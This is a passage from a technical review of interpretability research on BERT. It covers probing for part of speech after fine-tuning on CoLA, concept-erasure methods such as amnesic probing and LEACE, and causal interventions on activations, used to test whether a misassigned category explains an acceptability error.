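The evidence so far comes from pretrained models and may not hold after fine-tuning. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT-base on CoLA and compared linear probes before and after. They probed for properties of whole sentences, not for part of speech.

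Their most relevant probe detects whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words. After fine-tuning on CoLA, its accuracy on the first token's activation rose by an average of 4.73 points in layers 7 to 12. With the average of all the tokens' activations as input, it rose by 1.45 points. In the lower layers, accuracy hardly changed with either input. Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews lowered accuracy in the upper layers by 4.63 points for the first token and 3.24 points for the average, respectively.

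Mosbach and colleagues caution against concluding that CoLA teaches BERT about word order. A probe on the first token improved after fine-tuning, but it did not do significantly better than a probe on the average activation of pretrained BERT. In RoBERTa, they found that fine-tuning on CoLA spread the first token's attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers. Fine-tuning may therefore have moved existing information to where the classifier can read it. A fall in probe accuracy is equally ambiguous, because the information may be gone or may only have become harder for a linear probe to extract.

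Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, studied Russian and English models fine-tuned on acceptability. They treated each attention head's weights as a graph, with words as points and strong attention as links, and measured how much fine-tuning changed the graphs. The change grew steadily from the lower to the higher layers in the Russian BERT, but was mostly confined to the last four layers in the English BERT. If part of speech is easy to extract in the early layers, it probably remains so after fine-tuning on CoLA, though this is an inference from changes in attention, not a measurement of part of speech.

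The Russian results also suggest that a model can carry information about a fault without using it to judge the sentence. The fine-tuned model rejected only 20.0% of the sentences with faulty word forms, while a simple classifier that used features of the model's attention graphs rejected 53.9%. Part of this gain came from rejecting more sentences in general, since the classifier also accepted fewer of the acceptable sentences (80.6%, compared with 92.1% for the model). The graph features do not identify any word's category, so it is unclear whether part of speech was involved.

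Only Miaschi and colleagues measured part of speech before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT to identify the native language of an English sentence's writer, rather than to judge acceptability, training a separate model to distinguish Italian from each of ten other languages. Before fine-tuning, the probes' predictions of part-of-speech proportions and related features had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.27 for predictions from sentence length alone. Fine-tuning tended to make such predictions less accurate across the 68 linguistic features they tested. Identifying a writer's native language may require less grammatical information than judging acceptability, so the loss could be smaller for a CoLA model.

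### Ambiguous words and misjudged sentences

None of these studies reports a probe's accuracy specifically on noun–verb homographs or on sentences that a CoLA model misjudged. The "waltzes" explanation needs both measurements, because it concerns an ambiguous word in a sentence that the model gets wrong.

The closest result again comes from Miaschi and colleagues, who compared sentences that their fine-tuned models classified correctly with those they misclassified. The more accurately probes could recover a sentence's linguistic features, the more likely the model was to label it correctly. This fits the idea that missing or wrong grammatical information causes errors. But unusual sentences might be hard for both the probe and the model, for unrelated reasons. The features also describe whole sentences, such as the proportion of verbs, so they do not show which words the model treated as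 verbs.

A more direct test would be to take a BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, train a linear probe on its activations for words that have only one part of speech, and then apply the probe to homographs in both of their uses. The probe could not have memorised the usual tag of "waltzes", because the word would not be in its training data. If the probe was about as accurate on rare uses as on common ones, the activations would have to reflect the word's part of speech in its sentence.

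The researcher could then compare acceptable sentences that the model accepts with acceptable sentences of matching length and construction that it rejects. If the probe labelled nouns as verbs more often in the rejected sentences, the researcher's explanation would be more plausible, but this would not yet show that the wrong category caused the rejections.

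## Does BERT use the part-of-speech information it carries?

BERT relies on part-of-speech information when it predicts words, most clearly for function words such as "the" and "and". Researchers have shown this by erasing the information from BERT's activations and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Repeating this on a model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable would directly test Harding's Use criterion for that task, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

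Erasure is needed because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing*, found an example in BERT-base. A linear probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this information slightly raised the accuracy of BERT's word predictions, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure.

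### Amnesic probing

The method, called amnesic probing, has three steps:

1. Run tagged sentences through BERT and store the activations, as one would to train a probe.
2. Use the tags to find the directions in which the activations of different parts of speech differ. A direction here is a weighted sum of an activation's 768 numbers.
3. Remove those directions, so that the sums no longer vary from word to word. Then pass the changed activations to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

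In their main experiments, Elazar and colleagues changed the activations of the last layer, which go straight to the component that predicts the word.

Almost any change to the activations could lower BERT's accuracy, so a drop alone doesn't show that BERT was using parts of speech. The first check is to remove the same number of random directions. If that lowers accuracy as much, the experiment provides no evidence about whether BERT uses parts of speech.

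The second check tests whether the missing tags can account for the damage. The experimenter attaches a short vector identifying the word's correct ("gold") tag to each changed activation, then retrains the prediction component. If accuracy recovers, the tags were enough to make up for what the erasure removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the erasure might still have removed other information, and that the retrained component might have learned to compensate for it.

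### Three ways to erase a category

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 2) for nouns and (−1, 2) for verbs. Suppose also that the second number reflected how common a word is. The table shows what three methods of erasing the difference between nouns and verbs would do to four invented words.

| Word | Original | Iterative nullspace projection, round 1 | Round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
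|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare noun | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Common noun | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Rare verb | (−2, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Common verb | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to tell the categories apart, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this with new classifiers until they do no better than guessing the most common category. If θ is the classifier's direction, each round multiplies the activation by

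P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

where I leaves the activation as it is and the second term subtracts the part that lies along θ. In the example, the best classifier takes the first number minus the second, which separates the nouns from the verbs perfectly. After the first round, the nouns still have a higher average than the verbs (1.5 against 0.5 in each coordinate), so a second round is necessary. That round removes the only direction left. The method has erased the category, but also all information about how common the words are.

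Mean projection instead removes the direction from the average of one category to the average of all other words. Here that direction is (2, 0), so the method sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Nouns and verbs now both average (0, 2). With 45 tags, the method removes 45 directions in one step.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activations exactly when every category has the same average activation. This is because a linear probe's average score for the words in a category depends only on that category's average activation, so if nouns and verbs have the same average activation, the probe's average score for "noun" is the same for both.

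Their own method, also called LEACE (for "least-squares concept erasure"), equalises the averages while moving the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, Q picks out the part that correlates with the tags, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In the example, common words tend to have a higher first number. LEACE uses this pattern to replace the first number with an estimate based on the second, whereas mean projection replaces it with zero. The words move an average squared distance of 1 with LEACE and 2 with mean projection.

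### Erasing the tags of hidden words

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment with all three methods in 2025. As in their probing, they used both visible and hidden words. The hidden ones are more informative about grammar, because BERT can't copy them from the input. Before erasure, BERT predicted 57.0% of hidden words and 94.1% of visible ones correctly. This is its accuracy afterwards:

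| Word | Method | Fine tags erased | As many random directions removed | Coarse tags erased | As many random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Iterative nullspace projection | 13.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Hidden | Mean projection | 34.2% | 56.7% | 48.6% | 56.9% |
| Hidden | LEACE | 37.6% | 56.6% | 50.4% | 56.7% |
| Visible | Iterative nullspace projection | 14.6% | 4.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
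| Visible | Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Visible | LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With the two newer methods, erasing the fine tags of hidden words lowers BERT's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while removing random directions lowers it by less than half a point. Erasing only the coarse tags lowers it by 7 to 8 points. So most of the effect comes from finer distinctions, such as singular versus plural or the form of a verb, although erasing the fine tags also removes more directions (45 instead of 12).

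For fine tags, removing random directions with the older method did more harm than removing the ones that carry the tags. This happened because the method removed so many directions. For visible words, it removed 765 directions from a space with 768 dimensions. Many of these overlapped, so the activations could still vary in about 120 independent ways. Random directions almost never overlap, so removing 765 of them leaves only three dimensions. For hidden words, the method removed 900 directions, and removing 900 random ones would leave nothing. BERT would then have to predict the same word every time, which fits its accuracy of 4.7%. Because removing random directions destroyed nearly the whole space, the comparison doesn't show whether BERT uses fine tags.

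In the original study, the same method removed fewer directions (675 for hidden words and 585 for visible ones), and the fine tags passed the check. Erasing them from hidden words reduced accuracy to 6.0%, while removing random directions reduced it to 24.7%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to chance factors, such as the classifiers' starting weights, that affect how many rounds the method needs. The original conclusion about fine tags now looks right, but iterative nullspace projection was a poor way to reach it.

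### How good are the checks?

Removing an equal number of random directions is not an entirely fair comparison, even for the newer methods. Activations vary a lot in the directions that separate parts of speech, so removing those directions changes the activations more than removing random ones does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured this change by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way. The average similarity between the original and changed activations was 0.86 after erasing fine tags from hidden words with LEACE, and 0.97 after random removal.

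Their other results allow a better comparison. As a control for the older method's erasure of coarse tags, they removed 240 random directions. This changed the activations slightly more than LEACE did, with a similarity of 0.83, but BERT still predicted 54.3% of hidden words correctly, compared with 37.6% after LEACE. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the effect of erasing the tags.

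The gold-label check is less useful here. Once BERT received the correct fine tags and a retrained prediction component, its accuracy on hidden words rose to 67.0% after mean projection, 66.8% after LEACE and 64.0% after iterative nullspace projection. These are all above the original 57.0% because the correct tag of a hidden word is a strong hint that BERT normally lacks. Even iterative nullspace projection, the older method, passes the check, though it removed more than half of the independent dimensions. The check separates the methods somewhat better for visible words, where accuracy recovers to 92.2% with the older method and 96.8% with the newer ones.

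*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), an independent study of language models, also reports that part of speech matters to word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information harmed prediction more than removing information about named entities, such as people and places. Elazar and colleagues found the same order, but they warn against ranking properties this way because the erasures differ in size. Part of speech has more tags than most properties, so iterative nullspace projection removes more directions to erase it.

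### Which words suffer most?

Erasure affects some words much more than others. The next table compares both studies' results for hidden words after erasing the coarse tags. The original study used iterative nullspace projection. The last column estimates how many words the replication's figures are based on.

| Hidden word | Original study, before | Original study, after | Replication, points lost with mean projection | Replication, points lost with LEACE | Words in the replication |
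|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% | 67.7 | 67.7 | 34 |
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% | 80.0 | 60.0 | 5 |
| Pronoun | 70.3% | 33.2% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2 |
| Particle | 96.4% | 18.7% | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% | 5.1 | −0.9 | 117 |
| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The estimates are the smallest word counts that fit the percentages in the replication. For example, BERT's accuracy on determiners before erasure was 88.24%, which is 30 out of 34. By these estimates, the breakdown covers about 334 words, and one more or one fewer correct prediction on conjunctions would change their accuracy by 20 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues present the breakdown among their results for visible words, but it implies an overall accuracy of 57%, which matches their results for hidden words.

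The replication's breakdown is therefore weak evidence by itself. The original breakdown is more substantial, and random removal there hardly affected determiners (83.5%) and lowered conjunctions only to 72.9%. Elazar and colleagues also ran a tagging program on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 of these places before erasure and in 3,982 afterwards. In some sentences "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". A model that had lost part-of-speech information would be expected to make such mistakes, so they fit Harding's requirement that the output get worse in an expected way.

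English has few determiners and conjunctions, so knowing that the hidden word is a determiner leaves only a short list of candidates. Knowing that it is a verb leaves thousands, and BERT has to choose between them by meaning. If the context strongly suggests "eat", for instance, BERT may predict it without separate information that the word is a verb.

Accuracy may also understate the effect of erasure on nouns and verbs. BERT got more than half of them wrong before erasure, and accuracy doesn't fall when a wrong answer gets worse. If the text had "waltzes" and BERT predicted "dances" before erasure and "blue" afterward, its accuracy would stay the same.

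In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between one category and all the others. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for determiners, 1.4 for verbs and 1.2 for nouns, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for random removal. The distinction that matters in "John danced waltzes across the room" is therefore among those BERT relies on least to predict the hidden word itself. It could still matter a lot for how BERT processes the other words in a sentence, but erasing it at the last layer can't test that.

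### Which layers matter?

In an acceptability model, the last layer's activations for ordinary words can't affect the label, so part of speech can affect the label only if earlier layers use it.

Belrose and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT-base at a time, with the input words visible, and let the remaining layers run. Erasing it with LEACE had a mild effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas linear probes recover part of speech best from earlier layers. Another erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, did the most harm at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions while LEACE removed 17, so this peak may reflect general damage.

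BERT can repair an early erasure of part-of-speech information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After erasure from higher layers, the loss was between 17 and 46 points. The later layers can presumably recover a word's category from its identity and its neighbours, which the erasure leaves largely intact. A small effect from erasure at layer 4 may therefore mean that BERT restored the information, so Belrose and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

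Elazar and colleagues also found a different pattern for hidden words, with the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12. When they erased the tags from layer 2, probe accuracy in later layers stayed low, between 33% and 42%. BERT has less information for reconstructing a word's category when the word itself is hidden.

One way to prevent repairs is to erase the tags from every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, run the second layer on the changed activations, fit LEACE again there, and continue to the top. They tried this on Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models, which predict each token from the ones before it. The table gives the average prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from using only each token's overall frequency.

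| Model | Before | Random erasure | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that such models depend on part of speech. The LLaMA figures support them. The Pythia figures are harder to interpret because both scrubbed models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Missing information can't explain this on its own, so some of the harm must have come from feeding the layers activations unlike any in training. The same could be true of LLaMA to a lesser degree.

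### How BERT uses grammatical number

An experiment on whether a model uses a property is easier to interpret if the model can't do its task without that property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues chose subject–verb agreement for this reason in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). They hid the verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" and checked whether BERT-base gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To rank the two verbs correctly, BERT needs the information that "boy" is singular.

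They then erased number with iterative nullspace projection, either from the subject or from the hidden verb. Because number has only two values, they usually had to remove between 13 and 70 directions, far fewer than for fine part-of-speech tags. These are the resulting falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Layer | Number erased from the subject | Number erased from the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
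| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

Removing random directions at these layers reduced performance by at most one point. We would expect this pattern if BERT stores number at the subject, passes it to the verb's position by about layer 8, and uses it there to choose the verb form. This is among the clearest evidence that BERT uses a grammatical property, because the harm appears only where the information is needed.

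Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. When they took the directions that carry number in verbs and erased them from the subject noun, agreement hardly suffered. Erasing the noun directions from the hidden verb also had little effect. A layer that uses this number information must therefore treat nouns and verbs differently in some way, though it doesn't need a general category of noun or verb.

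This could matter for a word like "waltzes", which is plural as a noun but singular as a verb. If BERT processed the noun as a verb, it might also treat it as singular. In the lowest layer, a probe trained to read number from verbs systematically gave the wrong answer for nouns. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words may be responsible, such as "hit", which is a singular noun but also a plural verb form.

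Information about the subject's number mostly reached the verb indirectly, evidently through other words. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, even when they did this over many layers. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by up to 40 points. Information about the part of speech of "waltzes" could spread through a sentence in the same way.

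### From predicting words to judging sentences

All three erasure methods remove only what a linear probe can find. In the two-number example, suppose every noun were at (0, 2), half the verbs were at (0, 0) and the other half were at (0, 4). Both categories would average (0, 2), so they would already pass the test for successful erasure. But BERT's later layers are not linear and could still distinguish the nouns by their middle position. If erasure has no effect, BERT may be using part-of-speech information that the method didn't remove.

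*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) argues that such remnants are negligible, at least in models trained for translation and for converting sentences into logical form. After LEACE erased syntactic features, a linear probe almost never labelled every word in a sentence correctly. This is weak support, because a linear probe can't detect non-linear remnants and could label most words correctly without getting a whole sentence right. The study's control for side effects is more useful. Erasure only slightly harmed word-by-word translation of nouns, verbs and other content words, a task that requires no syntax.

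When erasing part of speech does have an effect, the cause could be the loss of a correlated property, most obviously a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, such as subject or object. Most words in the determiner relation are determiners, for example, so erasing one property removes much of the other. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also erased grammatical relations, and BERT's accuracy on hidden words fell from 57.0% to 44.6% with mean projection and to 48.2% with LEACE. Their results don't show how much of this drop shares a cause with the drop from erasing part of speech. The large effect on determiners and conjunctions could also come from losing a broad distinction between function words and content words.

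Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested leading methods for both problems and found that every method involved a trade-off between removing the target property completely and leaving other properties alone. Methods that changed a property to a different value were more complete and more reliable overall than methods that removed it. This gap remained between two methods that were otherwise almost identical, so it probably comes from changing the property rather than removing it. Erasing a property may therefore be a less reliable way to find out what BERT uses than changing it.

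The larger gap in the evidence is that these experiments on BERT test only word prediction. BERT could need part of speech to fill in a missing "the" and still judge complete sentences in some other way. Nayak and Timmapathini studied models fine-tuned on CoLA, as did Jumelet and Zuidema, but both pairs measured the influence of input words and did not erase categories from the activations. The nearest published work seems to be *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which applies amnesic probing to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. It erases semantic features, not parts of speech. It also tries the reverse, mnestic probing, which keeps only the dimensions that a probe has selected.

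The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. An experimenter could fine-tune BERT on CoLA, erase the tags from every layer with LEACE, and compare the resulting Matthews correlation with the score after random changes of the same size. The first token needs special care. Elazar and colleagues left the special tokens unchanged when they erased tags from intermediate layers, which made sense for word prediction. But in an acceptability model, the first token determines the label and may already contain information about the other words' categories.

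The score should drop, and the new errors should fall mainly on sentences whose faults the fine tags would reveal, such as "Maryann should leaving". A lower score alone would not be enough, because a badly damaged model might accept every sentence and drop to a correlation of zero.

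## How could a misassigned part of speech be shown to cause an error?

Erasing part-of-speech information from a model can show whether the model needs it across a whole task, but not why the model rejected a particular sentence. To show that BERT rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treated "waltzes" as a verb, an experimenter has to change only that word's category inside the model and check whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

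In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner defend experiments of this kind with the interventionist account of causation, which holds that X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. A probe alone can't establish that such an intervention would change Y.

### A protocol for one sentence

Nobody appears to have tested a part-of-speech error in an acceptability model this way. The experiment would have seven steps:

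1. Fine-tune BERT on CoLA without the "waltzes" sentence, perhaps 20 times with different random seeds (numbers that fix the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training sentences). Keep the copies that reject the sentence.
2. For each copy, train several probes on different sets of words, never including "waltzes". Check that they classify "waltzes" in this sentence as a verb.
3. Shift the activation of "waltzes" towards "noun", using some of the probes. Check that the others now classify it as a noun too.
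4. Run the remaining layers on the shifted activation, and record the new label and score.
5. Repeat step 4 with random shifts of the same length.
6. Repeat it with shifts that change other properties of the word, such as whether it is plural, but not its part of speech.
7. Take a similar sentence that the model correctly accepts, and shift its noun towards "verb". The model should now reject it.

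Steps 3 and 4 approximate what Harding calls a correct intervention. If the probes already find a noun in step 2, there is nothing to correct at that layer.

The results may differ between copies. Suppose that 14 of the 20 reject the sentence, that the probes find a verb in nine of these, and that the correction changes the label in seven of the nine. The evidence would then support the researcher's explanation for those seven copies, and the other seven that reject the sentence would probably need a different one.

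The experimenter should also choose the layer in advance, using other sentences, because someone who shifts every activation in turn may find one that changes the label by chance. If shifting the activation for "waltzes" alone has no effect, the next test is to shift several activations together.

### An invented example

Suppose the activation of "waltzes" had only two numbers, x and y, where x reflects whether the word is a noun and y how common it is. A probe gives "noun" a score of 2x, which corresponds to a probability of

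p(noun) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

In the misjudged sentence, the activation is (−0.5, 1.2). The probability of "noun" is 0.27, so the probe classifies the word as a verb. Changing x from −0.5 to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.73.

Whether this changes the label depends on the later layers. Suppose they compute an acceptability score of 1.5x + 0.5y − 0.3 in model A and y − 1.5 in model B, and each model accepts a sentence if its score is above zero. The table also includes the noun "letters" from "Mary wrote letters in the garden", which both models correctly accept.

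| Word and shift | Activation | p(noun) | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waltzes", unchanged | (−0.5, 1.2) | 0.27 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| "waltzes", towards "noun" | (0.5, 1.2) | 0.73 | 1.05 | −0.30 |
| "waltzes", towards "common word" | (−0.5, 2.2) | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| "letters", unchanged | (0.5, 1.8) | 0.73 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| "letters", towards "verb" | (−0.5, 1.8) | 0.27 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

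Models A and B both assign "waltzes" the wrong part of speech, but this causes the error only in model A. Correcting the part of speech in model A changes its label for the "waltzes" sentence, and the reverse shift makes it reject the sentence with "letters". Neither shift has any effect in model B, which rejects the "waltzes" sentence because the word is too rare. A probe could not tell the two models apart, since it would find the wrong part of speech in both.

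Making "waltzes" look more common is also just enough to change model A's label. An error can have more than one cause, so this doesn't refute the researcher's explanation. Correcting the part of speech raised the score by 1.5, while making the word look more common raised it by 0.5, so the part of speech had more influence here. This difference can't be seen from the labels alone.

Gradual shifts are also informative. Model A's label changes when x passes −0.2, where the probability of "noun" is still only 0.40. The probe and the later layers may separate nouns from verbs at different points.

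Random shifts are a poor comparison with only two numbers because so many of them would change the label. About 41% of random shifts of length 1 would do so for model A, and about 40% for model B. With 768 numbers, random shifts have too little effect. A random direction is then nearly perpendicular to the one direction that matters, so a shift of length 1 would typically change model A's score by about 0.06, when a change of 0.45 is needed. Nearly any deliberate shift would have a larger effect. A harder test would use the differences between pairs of real activations, such as those of two nouns, rescaled to the same length, because these shifts follow directions in which the model's activations vary.

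### Following a probe's gradient

A real probe uses many of an activation's 768 numbers, so the experimenter needs a way to decide how far to move each one. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used the probe's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each number on the probe's loss. Starting from the real activation z, they repeatedly applied an update of the form

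z ← z − η ∇L(g(z), p)

where g is the probe, p the prediction they wanted from it, L the loss and η the size of the step. They stopped when the loss had not improved for 5,000 updates. In the invented example, one step with η = 0.1 would move x from −0.5 to about −0.35 and leave y unchanged, because the probe ignores y.

Tucker, Qian and Levy changed BERT-large's representation of sentence structure rather than part of speech. They used sentences with two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Their most successful probe predicted how many links separate two words in the sentence's parse tree. When they used this probe to shift the model's activations towards the plural structure, plural verbs gained more probability than after a shift towards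 the singular one, at every layer from 4 to 21.

Another set of sentences comes closer to testing parts of speech. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the gap takes a word like "immediately" if the vet ran, and a word like "she" if the dog scratched the vet. Shifting the structure changed which kind of word BERT preferred. But a probe for each word's depth in the parse tree produced no consistent effect on either set, though it predicted depth well.

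They also tested a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, with inputs such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" None of their probes changed its answers consistently, and they suggested that this model might not use sentence structure at all.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022). They suspected that the earlier probes had relied on one copy of the information while the later layers used another. To look for duplicates, they estimated how much information each half of an activation in BERT-base's fourth layer contained about a word's depth in the parse tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6, and the whole activation only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

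They therefore masked a random part of the activation at each training step, which forces the probe to rely on every copy. With these "dropout probes", shifting the structure did change the question-answering model's answers. Dropout probes predicted structure less accurately than ordinary ones, so the most accurate probe is not always the best for an intervention. The 2021 experiments used a larger BERT and trained the probes for less time, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the 2022 study also compared both kinds of probe on the same model, and the dropout probes had larger effects.

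The 2022 study also corrected the model's representation of sentence structure, which is close to what the "waltzes" experiment requires. The question-answering model received 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Only the verb form shows whether the question is about the keys or the cabinet. Shifting the fourth layer's activations towards the correct structure improved the model's answers without retraining. This is good evidence that a correction can repair errors in a fine-tuned BERT, though the study reports only overall scores, not the causes of individual mistakes.

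In two BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the same method never changed the predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. One of these models was 99% accurate on sentences designed to test how it handles sentence structure, and the method hardly changed that accuracy. An acceptability model could respond as the question-answering model did, or it could show as little effect as these two.

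A gradient step towards "noun" can also disturb other properties. Harding proposes adding a penalty to the loss for each property that should stay the same:

L = CE(p, g(z)) + Σ λᵧ CE(gᵧ(z₀), gᵧ(z))

CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. z₀ is the original activation, gᵧ is a probe for a property Y that the experimenter wants to preserve, and λᵧ sets how much weight Y gets. For "waltzes", the properties to preserve should include its plural number and the word it depends on. Harding presents the idea as new and does not test it.

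### Reflecting an activation

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) changes a category more directly. Its method, AlterRep, finds directions that separate two categories, using the same repeated classifiers as erasure. It then gives the activation's component along each direction the sign of the desired category and multiplies it by a constant α, instead of removing the component. In the invented example, α = 1 turns x = −0.5 into 0.5, which is the shift in the table.

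Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". They shifted BERT's activation for the missing verb towards "inside the clause" or "outside the clause" and measured the probability that BERT gave to the wrong choice between "is" and "are".

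In BERT-base, shifts towards the wrong category raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Shifts towards the right category lowered it by at most 2 points, but the average probability of error was only 8% to begin with, so there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, shifts towards the right category lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points, at layer 6.

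That last result is the closest published parallel to the "waltzes" experiment, because it comes from correcting a grammatical category on sentences the model misjudged. It is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual errors the correction fixed. The random control is also most important for these sentences, because BERT gave the wrong verb more than half the probability in each of them. An intervention that merely made the model less certain would move the figure towards 50% and look like an improvement.

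The controls on the whole test set are encouraging. Shifts based on ten sets of random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. The relative-clause shifts had no significant effect where the boundary shouldn't matter, such as when both nouns were singular or the sentence had no relative clause. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT has a category that covers more than one type of relative clause.

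Probes could detect the boundaries at every layer, but only shifts in the middle layers had the predicted effect. An experiment on "waltzes" could therefore miss the effect if its layer were chosen for high probe accuracy. AlterRep handles properties with two values, so it suits a contrast between nouns and verbs. With more categories, moving a word away from "verb" would not by itself make it a noun.

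### Swapping activations between sentences

An interchange intervention takes an activation from one run of the model and puts it into another. A blog post from Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the intermediate sum would be 4 and the output 9. For 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum would be 9. If we replace the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

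An experimenter who thinks a certain part of the network stores the intermediate sum can copy that part's value from the second run into the first. If the network then outputs 14, the result supports the hypothesis. If the network and the simple algorithm give the same output after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its steps correctly summarise what the network's parts do. The proportion of swaps on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

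For the "waltzes" error, one could run the model on "John danced two waltzes across the room" and copy the activation of "waltzes" into the original sentence. The word stays the same, so a change in the label couldn't come from replacing a word the model finds rare. As a control, one could copy the activation from "she waltzes every Friday", where the word really is a verb, and the model should still reject the original sentence.

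Harding raises two problems with swaps of this kind. The activation from the other sentence might have the wrong category, so the experimenter has to check it with probes. A swap also replaces everything in the activation, including information about the preceding "two". The swap shows what would happen if the model processed "waltzes" as it did in a different sentence, which isn't quite the same as processing it correctly in this one.

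Earlier swaps in BERT tested how the model succeeds rather than why it fails. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) studied a BERT that judged whether one sentence followed from another, and tested only examples that the model had labelled correctly. It found that almost every step of a logical algorithm matched BERT on a significant number of these examples, but not on all of them. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a BERT trained on this task was about 90% accurate and only partially represented relations between phrases such as "stale bread" and "bread". An algorithm can therefore be right about some of a model's judgements and wrong about others, including the error that needs explaining.

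### Distributed alignment search

Swapping a whole activation changes too much, but swapping a few of its numbers can miss a property that is spread over many of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. It computes two internal numbers:

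h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b
h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

where a and b are the inputs. The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. For inputs 0 and 1, the total is −1.2, so the network correctly outputs "false".

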